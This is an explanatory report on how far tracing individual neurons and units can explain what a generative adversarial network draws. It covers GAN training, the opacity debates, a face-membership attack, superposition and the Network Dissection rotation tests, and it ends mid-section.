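# Interpretability of generative adversarial networks: what tracing individual neurons can and cannot explain

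## What is a GAN, and how does it make a picture?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained together so that one learns to produce new images resembling a given collection of photographs. That network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the collection or from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Over the following years, GANs became the dominant method for generating faces and for converting one kind of image into another (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-centric generative AI models*).

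A trained generator is a fixed series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the file can run it and print every intermediate value. People still call it a black box because they can seldom work out from those values why the picture came out as it did. How much they could learn depends on what kind of numbers the values are. The smallest piece of the generator is a single neuron.

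### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in an artificial network computes one number, called its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

Suppose a neuron has the inputs 0.5 and −1, the weights 2 and 1, and a bias of 0.25. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so adding the bias gives a total of 0.25. The last step is often the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The total is positive, so the activation is 0.25.

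If the second input changes to −2, the total falls to −0.75 and ReLU outputs zero. (A "leaky" ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small factor instead; with a factor of 0.2, the output would be −0.15.) Before this change, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. After it, the same increase has no effect under ordinary ReLU, because the total stays below zero. The first input's effect on the output therefore depends on the second input as well as on the weight of 2.

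This last function is the network's non-linearity. Without it, a deep network could do no more than a single step of multiplying and adding, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same earlier numbers as inputs, and a deep network is a stack of layers in which each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

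Training sets the network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights and uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program then moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

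### Convolution, and why a unit is not a neuron

The first GANs mostly used fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer. Tselepi and colleagues credit a 2015 design, DCGAN, with making GANs far more effective by switching to convolutional layers, which work on small regions of the image.

A convolutional layer arranges its numbers in a grid, like pixels. It has a set of filters, each a small block of weights that typically covers 3 by 3 positions. The network applies the same filter at every position and gets one activation at each. If a filter has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, its activation is high wherever the input drops from left to right, such as at a vertical edge that is brighter on the left. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel.

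So "neuron" could mean two things. In this report, it means a single activation, from one filter at one position. The whole channel, meaning one learned filter with an activation at every position, is better called a "unit". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses "unit" in this sense, but many GAN papers call the whole channel a neuron.

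A layer with 512 units on a 16 by 16 grid has 512 × 256 = 131,072 neurons, 256 for each unit. Someone who switches off "one neuron" but means a unit therefore changes 256 numbers, spread across the whole picture.

Sharing filters also reduces the number of weights. If the previous layer has 512 channels too, each 3-by-3 filter needs 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, and the layer needs about 2.4 million. A fully connected layer between two such grids would need more than 17 billion.

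### The contest between the two networks

The generator's input is the latent vector, a list of random numbers usually written z. The image that the generator makes from it is G(z). For any image x, the discriminator outputs D(x), the estimated probability that x is a real training image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both. Their objective puts the contest into one line:

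```
min over G, max over D:   E[ log D(x) ]  +  E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]
```

E stands for an average. The first term averages over real images. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the discriminator gives every real image a probability of 1, and it falls as those probabilities fall. The second term averages over random latent vectors and is highest when the discriminator gives every generated image a probability of 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. Since G appears only in the second term, the generator can lower the sum only by producing images that the discriminator gives a higher probability of being real.

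For example, if the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until its images also get 0.9, the second term drops to log 0.1 and the sum to about −2.41. The discriminator then has to change. If it cannot separate the two kinds of image, the best it can do is output 0.5 for every image, which gives a sum of about −1.39.

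For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best possible discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how common an image is among real photographs and p_g is how common it is among generated images. An image three times as common among photographs as among generated images gets 3/4. Substituting this formula into the objective that the generator minimizes gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the photographs, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image.

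The proof in "Generative Adversarial Nets" assumes that G and D can be any functions. Real networks have a limited number of weights, so the guarantee no longer holds, as the paper notes, and in practice GAN training is often unstable. Training alternates between the networks, with one small update to the discriminator and then one to the generator. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The quantity the generator is meant to minimise, log(1 − D(G(z))), is then almost flat, so it gives hardly any indication of which way to move the weights. In the paper, the generator is therefore trained to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and a much stronger signal at the start.

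The generator receives no photographs during training. It learns about them only through the discriminator, as backpropagation uses the effect of each generated pixel on D's output to adjust the generator's weights. The objective depends only on whole images, so it doesn't require any particular neuron inside the generator to represent a window or a nose.

### One picture through Progressive GAN

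In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), Karras, Aila and colleagues built a generator simple enough to follow from end to end. Bau and colleagues studied a version trained on photographs of kitchens. It turns 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256-pixel image through 15 convolutional layers.

The first layer turns the 512 latent numbers into 512 channels on a 4-by-4 grid. Each of its 8,192 neurons computes a weighted sum of all 512 numbers, so every latent number can affect every part of the picture. A second layer, with 3-by-3 filters, works on the same grid. The generator then doubles the grid to 8 by 8 by copying each value into a 2-by-2 block, and applies two more convolutional layers. It repeats this doubling until the grid reaches 256 by 256.

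| Grid | Convolutional layers | Units per layer | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 16 × 16 | 2 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 32 × 32 | 2 | 512 | 524,288 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 128 × 128 | 2 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 256 × 256 | 2 | 64 | 4,194,304 |
| 256 × 256, colour | 1 | 3 | 196,608 |

The last layer has no non-linearity. At each pixel, it takes three weighted sums of the previous layer's 64 channels, which give the pixel's red, green and blue values.

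The layer shapes that Karras and colleagues list add up to roughly 5,000 units, 16 million neurons and 23 million weights and biases. About nine-tenths of the weights are in layers with grids of 32 by 32 or smaller, where a person would not yet recognise anything as pixels. More than half of the neurons, however, are in the two layers just before the colour output.

Two design details matter when tracing a signal through the generator. Every layer except the last uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. After each 3-by-3 convolution, the generator also rescales all the activations at a position together so that their average square is one. If one unit's activation at a position grows, the others there shrink, even though no weight connects them.

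Progressive GAN is named for its training method. Karras and colleagues began with networks that handled only 4-by-4 images and gradually added layers for higher resolutions, so the networks learned large-scale layout before fine detail. The discriminator mirrored the generator, reducing pixels to a single number. Instead of the 2014 objective, they mainly used the later Wasserstein loss, under which the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score rather than a probability. The discriminator was needed only for training, so the generator makes pictures without it.

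*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the latent vector enters the generator. A separate eight-layer network first converts the latent vector, z, into a second vector, w, which sets the strength of every unit at each layer. The generator builds every image from the same learned 4-by-4 grid. Fresh random noise at each layer supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs.

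### Where GANs stand in 2026

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the dominant way to make images, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using a network that has learned to predict the noise in a corrupted image. Training is stable because this is an ordinary prediction task with no opposing network. The resulting models also cover the variety of their training images better than GANs do and are easier to steer with a text prompt. However, generating each image takes more computation. An early and influential diffusion model took 1,000 steps per image. Better sampling methods have cut this to tens, but each step is still a full pass through a large network, while a GAN needs only one pass per image.

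GANs have also stayed competitive on some benchmarks. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. Tselepi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, a GAN with 9.4 million parameters reached an FID of 2.64, while diffusion models needed three to twelve times as many parameters for similar scores. On ImageNet, a much more varied collection, they list the best GAN's FID as 2.32 for 256-by-256 images. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports 2.18 on the same benchmark with a model that also generates each image in a single pass. However, FID is a poor measure of how well a model follows a written prompt, which is a large part of what people now want from image generators.

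Adversarial training has remained in use more than stand-alone GANs have, and much of it now happens inside diffusion systems. Many of these systems run diffusion on a compressed version of the image, then use a separate decoder to produce the pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains its decoder with a GAN loss and two measures of reconstruction error, and *RoAR-VAE* (2026) also uses a discriminator in its first training stage. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) tests the idea on diffusion models that work on pixels directly. It takes two finished models and further trains two copies of each on the same data, one with an added GAN loss and one without. The copies trained with the GAN loss scored better.

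The other main use is to speed up diffusion models. A developer takes a trained diffusion model and trains a copy to do in one or a few steps what the original does in many. If the loss is plain squared error, the copy tends towards the average of all plausible outputs, which looks blurred. A discriminator penalises that blur, since real images do not have it. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sound, replacing the squared-error loss with adversarial training in the final stage to produce a one-step generator. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several video systems built this way, including one that produces a compressed frame per pass for live streaming.

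Li, You and Huang (2026) say in *ROAD* that most such work uses the adversarial loss only to assist a heavier objective. They instead copied the weights of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator and trained it with only a single adversarial loss. It reached an FID of 11.03, better than the multi-step original by their measurements. The generator turns random noise and a prompt into an image in one pass and was trained against a discriminator, so it is a GAN in everything except its starting weights. But it has about 2 billion parameters, compared with the kitchen generator's 23 million, and also takes a text prompt, so findings about the units of the older networks would need to be checked again before anyone relied on them here.

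## What does it mean to call a GAN a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how it turns one into the other. Foka notes in *Forging Emotions* (2023) that critics often call GANs black boxes. They can mean that the inside of the network is secret, that it is public but too large for anyone to go through, or that a person could go through it and still not know what the numbers stand for.

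Secrecy is an obstacle when a company offers a GAN through a website, because users receive the pictures but never see the weights, but not with Progressive GAN, whose weights anyone can download. Size and meaning are harder to tell apart because large networks usually pose both problems. Either can occur alone, though. A telephone directory with a million entries is too long to read through even though every line makes sense, while a ten-digit message in an unknown cipher takes a second to read but makes no sense.

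Philosophers call such obstacles to knowledge "opacity" and their absence "transparency". In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, and the second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third remains even for an expert with full access, and Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises many variables at once and how people reason. Training a GAN fits this description because it adjusts millions of weights together to lower a single number.

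### Too large to work through

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency as the opposite of being a black box and proposes three tests for it. Lipton was thinking mainly of supervised learning, where a network learns to match answers that people supply, but the tests also make sense for a generator.

A model is "simulatable" if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Based on its layer shapes, the kitchen generator performs about 28 billion multiplications per picture. A person doing one per second without stopping would need almost 900 years. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the kitchen generator is not simulatable under any plausible reading of the word.

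Many systems that aren't neural networks would fail too. Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree, which sorts cases by a long series of yes-or-no questions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his tests, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

"Decomposability" requires an intuitive explanation for each input, weight and calculation. Lipton's example is a step in a decision tree that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The kitchen generator fails this requirement from the start because its inputs are random numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The 200th latent number represents the lighting or the size of the room only if training happened to make it so.

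"Algorithmic transparency" concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof about GANs does not guarantee this, because it assumes networks with no limit on what they can compute.

### Which steps would a person need to know?

Someone who finished the 900 years of arithmetic would have reproduced the picture but might understand it no better than before. A definition from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, helps to explain why. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

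Whether a GAN is opaque depends largely on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys says that this varies with the kind of process. If every multiplication counts, the kitchen generator is essentially opaque to human beings. So is the software that shrinks a large photograph, but hardly anyone finds that software mysterious, because one short rule covers all of its calculations. If the relevant elements are instead whatever would explain why the generator put a window in the left-hand wall, nobody has a list of them.

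Humphreys illustrates the problem with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and someone would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had the concept of temperature, but Humphreys notes that people have to introduce new descriptions for the patterns that appear in some simulations. The middle layers of a generator may also need new descriptions.

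Philosophers disagree about whether opacity always comes from human limits. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers use "opacity" for a property of the system and others for the situation of the person studying it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues against Humphreys that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the person's limitations. A GAN could be opaque in both ways. Its size is a problem only because people have limited time and memory. But if it generated images of windows without any intermediate step that corresponded to a window, even someone with unlimited time and memory could not find such a step. Experiments are needed to determine whether a GAN has these steps.

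### Knowing the code without knowing the method

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, doubts that working through the steps is the right goal. Slowing a program down until a person could check each step would not show how the steps combine to produce the result. Tracing one input would not be enough either, since that input might be unusually easy to follow, for example if it immediately triggers an error message. The kitchen generator has no such shortcuts, but the objection still applies because following the 28 billion multiplications behind one kitchen would reveal little about how the generator produces another.

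Creel separates three kinds of knowledge about a computer system:

- Functional transparency is knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware involved.

Run transparency is easy to get for a published generator. Anyone who saves the latent vector can repeat the run, though with StyleGAN they must also save the random noise. Structural transparency is partly available, since the code is short and it is clear what each layer's arithmetic does.

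Functional transparency is the kind that GANs lack. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. The GAN objective fits on a single line, but nobody can state the rules by which the trained weights turn 512 numbers into an image of a kitchen. Creel reaches the same conclusion about image classifiers. A person could trace every neuron's response in a small classifier and still not know why it classified an image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

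The distinction matters because different tasks need different knowledge. An artist who wants the same face again needs only a record of the run. A developer who wants to rule out distorted faces in advance would need to know the rules, or generate many faces and look at them.

### No right answer to check against

Most of this applies to any large network, but with GANs it is also hard to say what counts as a correct output. When a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, anyone can see the mistake and start looking for its cause. A plain generator offers no such starting point. If it puts a window above the sink, nobody can say that it should have put a cupboard there, because there is no correct kitchen for a given list of random numbers and the training photographs come without labels or reasons.

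The generator was trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, scored highly. It draws windows as it does because earlier versions of the discriminator gave such images higher scores. Explaining why the generator draws them this way therefore means explaining the discriminator too, which is just as hard to interpret and kept changing throughout training.

The discriminator can be a poor substitute for the distribution of real photographs, which it represents in theory. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that discriminators tend to overfit, labelling real photographs as fake if they were not in the training set. Even FID relies on a learned network, because it compares images by the features that a trained classifier extracts.

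### Offert: images that hide their assumptions

Some GANs repair or convert existing images, so their output can be right or wrong. Offert (2021) argues in *Latent Deep Space* that these GANs are both technically and epistemically opaque when scientists use them. Technical opacity is the familiar difficulty of understanding the network. Offert uses "epistemic opacity" to mean that the finished image conceals what the knowledge in it is based on, which differs from Humphreys's use of the term.

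Offert's main example is GalaxyGAN, which Schawinski and colleagues built in 2017 to sharpen noisy telescope images. They degraded clear pictures of galaxies and trained a GAN to turn each degraded copy back into the original. It recovered more detail than standard methods can extract from a noisy image. The extra detail came from what the network had learned from its training images, and Schawinski and colleagues warned that it fails on objects that were rare or absent in those images. Offert writes that GANs "fail silently" because the network still produces a coherent image when it fails, with no gap or smudge to mark the error.

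The consequences could be more serious in medicine. In 2018, Cohen, Luck and Honari trained a GAN to convert one type of brain scan into another, using training data with too many or too few tumours in one of the two types. In the converted scans, the GAN added tumours that the patients did not have or removed real ones.

Offert's warning is sound for uses like these, but he overstates parts of the argument. He writes that looking at galaxies with a GAN means looking "into the GAN latent space exclusively", but GalaxyGAN takes the telescope image as its input, so its output depends on the telescope as well as the training set.

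Simple methods can also fail silently. A formula that fills in missing pixels by averaging their neighbours relies on an assumption that the finished picture does not show. Anyone can find that assumption by reading the formula, but people have to discover a GAN's assumptions by testing it, as Cohen and colleagues did when they varied the training data. Astronomers can learn from such tests how a method can go wrong in general, but not which details in its picture of a newly observed galaxy are false.

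Offert ends by saying that the deeper problem, learning from examples, does not depend on architecture, so his argument gives little reason to think GANs are more opaque than other learned systems that do the same job. The argument is also weaker when applied to the kitchen generator, unless someone treats its pictures as evidence about real kitchens.

### López-Rubio: categories inside the network

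López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from experiments identifying units in GANs that go with particular kinds of object, such as trees or doors. Switching those units off tends to remove the objects from the picture. This counts against one traditional reason for calling neural networks black boxes, the belief that each thing they learned was spread across all their units, so that nobody could say which part handled which category.

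A GAN learns to make kitchens from photographs of kitchens, with no list of the objects in them. López-Rubio therefore concludes that categories such as "chair" and "table" reflect structure in the images themselves. He accepts that tracing one output through millions of connections is exceptionally complex, and cites Creel on the lack of functional transparency. But he thinks the discovery of these units has completely changed the situation.

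Labeling individual units undermines the claim that a GAN's internals are meaningless to people. In Lipton's terms, it makes the generator partly decomposable. But labeling a unit "window" doesn't explain what activates it or how later layers turn its activation into panes and a frame, so the rules that Creel asks for are still missing.

The labels also depend on people. Researchers can match a unit only to a category that someone has marked in a set of images, and López-Rubio acknowledges that the results vary with how close a match they require and how much human judges agree. His claim that the networks learn without human information about the objects needs some qualification, because people chose photographs of one type of room, and photographers usually frame a room to show what is in it. He also reports that some architectures learn their task without developing such categories, so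 finding them in one GAN does not guarantee that another has them.

Offert and López-Rubio could both be right about the same network. Suppose researchers found a unit in a scan converter that produced tumours in the converted images. They would understand the converter better and might be able to see when it was adding a tumour. But they would still need other evidence about the patient to know whether the tumour was real.

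### Faces that reveal the training data

People can also learn a good deal about a GAN without examining its internal workings. Foka trained GANs on Instagram photographs tagged "happy" or "sad", then tried to judge what the GANs had learned by looking only at the training images and the outputs, a method called black-box exploration. Webster and colleagues used generated faces to find out whose photographs the GAN had learned from.

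The attack needs generated faces and a list of candidate people, with photographs of each. The attacker trains a face-recognition network on those photographs, which need not include any from the GAN's training set. The GAN then generates about twice as many faces as there are candidates, and the recognition network matches each face to the candidate it most resembles. If all candidates were matched equally often, each would be matched about twice. Under the stricter of two thresholds, the attacker names only people who are matched about 20 times or more.

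Webster and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN with 8,631 candidates:

| People in the training set | Named people who were in it | Expected from guessing | Share of training people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 people, 40,000 photographs | 69.5% | 1.29% | 36.9% |
| 880 people, 320,000 photographs | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.34% |
| 80 people with 300 photographs each, among 2,000 with 20 each (results for the 80) | 56.2% | 0.93% | 22.5% |

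The attack correctly identified about 41 of the 111 people in the smallest training set, but did little better than guessing when the set contained 880 people. As the last row shows, variety alone did not protect people who appeared unusually often. StyleGAN's image quality, measured by FID, levelled off after about 17,000 iterations, but the attack kept gaining precision with further training.

MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* presented the study as a challenge to the idea that neural networks are black boxes that reveal nothing about what goes on inside. The study does show that a GAN can reveal information about its training data. But the attack uses none of the generator's weights or activations, so it would work just as well on a network whose internals are hidden. Knowing that a person was in the training set does not explain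 which units produce that person's likeness, or how.

The same article describes work at Nvidia that did use networks' internal values. Jan Kautz's team stopped image-recognition models partway through their calculations and reconstructed the input image from the intermediate values. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals, so those values must have preserved much of the information in the image. But an algorithm can recover an image from thousands of activations even if no one knows what any of them represents.

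## Why does following every signal not explain the picture?

Anyone who saves the latent vector can rerun the kitchen generator and get exactly the same activations. A complete record of them takes about 65 megabytes at four bytes each, and anyone can check an entry by redoing one weighted sum.

The record is also complete. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) divides a generator at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn the latent vector, z, into activations, r, and the later layers turn r into the picture. Since the later layers receive only r, it must contain enough information to determine whether the picture has a window. We still have to find out how r encodes the window.

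The latent vector also determines everything in the picture, but its 512 random numbers don't explain why there is a window above the sink. A useful explanation would identify the activations that made the difference and what they represent, and tracing has trouble with both.

### Sixty-nine billion routes

Layer 5 of the kitchen generator, the first on the 16-by-16 grid, is a sensible place to look for windows. Bau and colleagues (2020) found that its units matched more kinds of objects and parts than those of any other layer. Suppose someone wants to know how the 200th latent number affects one unit there. Each route between them passes through one unit in each of layers 1 to 4. Those layers have 512 units each, and every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before, so there are 512 × 512 × 512 × 512 routes, or about 69 billion.

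This count treats each unit as one stop, ignoring the positions within it. The filters in layers 2 to 5 each cover 3 by 3 positions, so a single layer-5 neuron can have up to 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 times as many routes leading to it, or about 450 trillion. Neurons near the edge of the grid have fewer. Continuing the trace to the red value of one pixel gives about 2 × 10³⁴ routes, even when positions are ignored.

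Each route's contribution is the latent number multiplied by all the weights along the route, by 0.2 wherever the leaky ReLU received a negative total, and by the factors the generator used to rescale the activations. The contributions of all the routes, including those that start at a bias, add up exactly to the activation at the end.

A computer can total the routes without listing them, because the generator adds up the signals at every neuron before passing them on. If each unit counts as one stop, the total for one latent number and one layer-5 unit takes fewer than 800,000 multiplications. Backpropagation routinely finds such totals. However, the total is a single number, such as 0.03. It measures how strongly the unit would respond to a slight change in the latent number, but it doesn't show why.

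Having many routes therefore doesn't rule out an explanation, because if a few dozen carried nearly all of the effect, a person could read those and ignore the rest. But large contributions might also cancel. If one group of routes contributed 5 and another −4.9, the total would be 0.1, and leaving out either group would badly misstate it. Even if the list of strong routes were short, the effect of one signal would usually depend on the others.

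### When two inputs matter only together

Suppose a neuron with inputs a and b computes ReLU(a + b − 1). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If either input drops to 0, the output drops to 0. Removing either input alone therefore lowers the output by 1, and the two drops add up to 2, which is twice the output. There is no fact about what share of the output "came through" a's connection.

If a neuron computed only a + b, each input's contribution would be clear. The output would be 2, removing either input would lower it by 1, and the two losses would add up to the output. In the ReLU example, the routes contribute 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the bias. Their sum is correct, but it doesn't determine whether the bias should reduce a's share or b's. Adding the inputs one at a time gives all the credit to whichever comes second. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each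 input half the credit, although neither could produce half the output alone.

Inputs can also be redundant. Suppose two neurons in a row compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input drops to 0. It falls to 0 only when both do. A researcher who removed the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this criticism of experiments on image classifiers, where removing single units can mislead because several units may do similar work.

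The strength of a signal also matters. If a and b are both 0.5, the neuron in the first example outputs 0, but doubling them raises the output to 1. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a whole layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. So a route understood in one kitchen may work differently in another where the same pattern is stronger or weaker.

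The kitchen generator's rescaling, which keeps the average squared value at each position at one, also makes units interact. If a position had only two units, both at 1, setting one to zero before the rescaling would raise the other to about 1.41. With 512 units at a position, removing a typical one raises the rest by only about 0.1%, but removing an unusually strong one would have a larger effect. A layer of 512 units also contains 130,816 pairs and about 22 million groups of three, any of which might interact in later layers.

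### Neurons that stand for several things

Even if someone solved the problem of credit and produced a short list of the neurons responsible for the window, the list would be of little use unless people could also tell what those neurons represent.

In a local code, the simplest arrangement, one neuron stands for windows and another for stoves. In a distributed representation, a window is a pattern of activations across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many such patterns. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, starts from the single-neuron view, though he calls it simplistic and accepts that mainstream neuroscience is now closer to distributed coding. He thinks the older view is still worth testing in artificial networks because researchers can examine every neuron in them.

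A distributed representation can preserve all of its information while making it hard to read from any single neuron. For example, one neuron's activation might be the strength of "window" plus the strength of "stove", and another's might be the strength of "window" minus the strength of "stove". If the activations are 5 and 1, half their sum gives 3 for "window", and half their difference gives 2 for "stove". A later layer can do this arithmetic in one step, but a person who looked only at the first neuron would see it rise for windows in some pictures and for stoves in others.

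A neuron like this is polysemantic, meaning it responds to or helps produce several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes some apparent cases from an image classifier. Its method searches for an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For one neuron, the search tended to end with the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image it started from.

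The sum-and-difference example uses two neurons for two features, where a feature is a property such as the presence of a window. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the features may point in directions that do not line up with the neurons, as in the sum-and-difference example. Noise during training can also make neurons polysemantic.

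### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study it with a network that compresses a list of feature values, x, and then tries to restore it:

```
h  = W x                 (compress: fewer neurons than features)
x' = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )    (restore: the same weights in reverse, plus a bias)
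```

On a graph whose axes are the two neurons' values, each feature is an arrow of length 1. Three arrows can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so the best arrangement is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart. For example, A can be (1, 0), B can be (−0.5, 0.87) and C can be (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then rises for A and falls for B or C. The second doesn't change for A, rises for B and falls for C. Both neurons can be negative because they have no ReLU of their own.

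To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. The reading for A works out as A's own strength minus half of B's and half of C's, and the readings for B and C follow the same pattern. With the bias set to zero, the results are:

| Active features | Two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
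| B = 1 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C = 1 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0.4 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its interference always makes the readings of the other two negative. ReLU sets these readings to zero, so the network restores all three features perfectly.

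When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading. If both are at full strength, the network restores them at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the network does not restore the weaker one at all. When all three features are equally strong, they cancel out, and the two neurons have the same values as when no feature is active.

The arrangement helps only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. A network with one neuron for A and one for B would miss C whenever it appeared, so its average squared error would be about 0.05. The triangle's average error is about 0.004. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, which is worse than the other network's 0.50.

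Someone who traced every signal through this tiny network could still misinterpret it by reading one neuron at a time. A value of 0.5 in the first neuron could mean A alone at half strength or A and B together at full strength. The second neuron distinguishes these two cases, but neither neuron has a fixed meaning on its own.

### Random directions and the rotation test

The triangle shows that single neurons can be a poor place to look for meaning, but real networks may be arranged differently. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units in the same layer. The test images that activated a unit most often had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of a handwritten digit. The images that most activated a random direction seemed to have just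 as much in common. The paper reports this for both a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, and concludes that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to individual units.

But they judged the images by eye, and people are good at finding something in common among ten pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement. They used a large collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared those areas with the outlines of every concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if that score was above 0.04.

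That bar is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share only about 8% of their area. But this is partly a result of the method. If a concept covers 5% of the total image area and a unit's top 0.5% of activations fall entirely inside it, the score is still only 0.1. In a separate check, limited to units that people could interpret, human raters considered 71% of the method's labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

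For the main test, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in that layer. Each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones, much as the sum and difference were mixtures of "window" and "stove". They noted that a later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network would classify every image as before. The rotated units matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals, but they should have matched about as many if meaning were spread evenly over all directions. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Bau later gave the counts as 72 concepts before the rotation and 18 after. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the test on two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and the other on objects, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

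This is good evidence against the strong claim that single units are no better than random directions, at least in these classifiers. It doesn't show that single units are the best place to look, because a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit does. Sparse autoencoders are based on this idea. The test also counts only patterns named on its list, so it might miss some real similarities that Szegedy and colleagues saw.

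In the rotation test, a person could record every activation in either the original or the rotated network, but many more of the original's units match something people have a word for. Both networks produce the same outputs, so a network can work equally well whether or not people can interpret its neurons.

### Do the readable units matter?

A unit may have a clear meaning and still contribute little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They gave each unit a selectivity score by comparing its average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

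```
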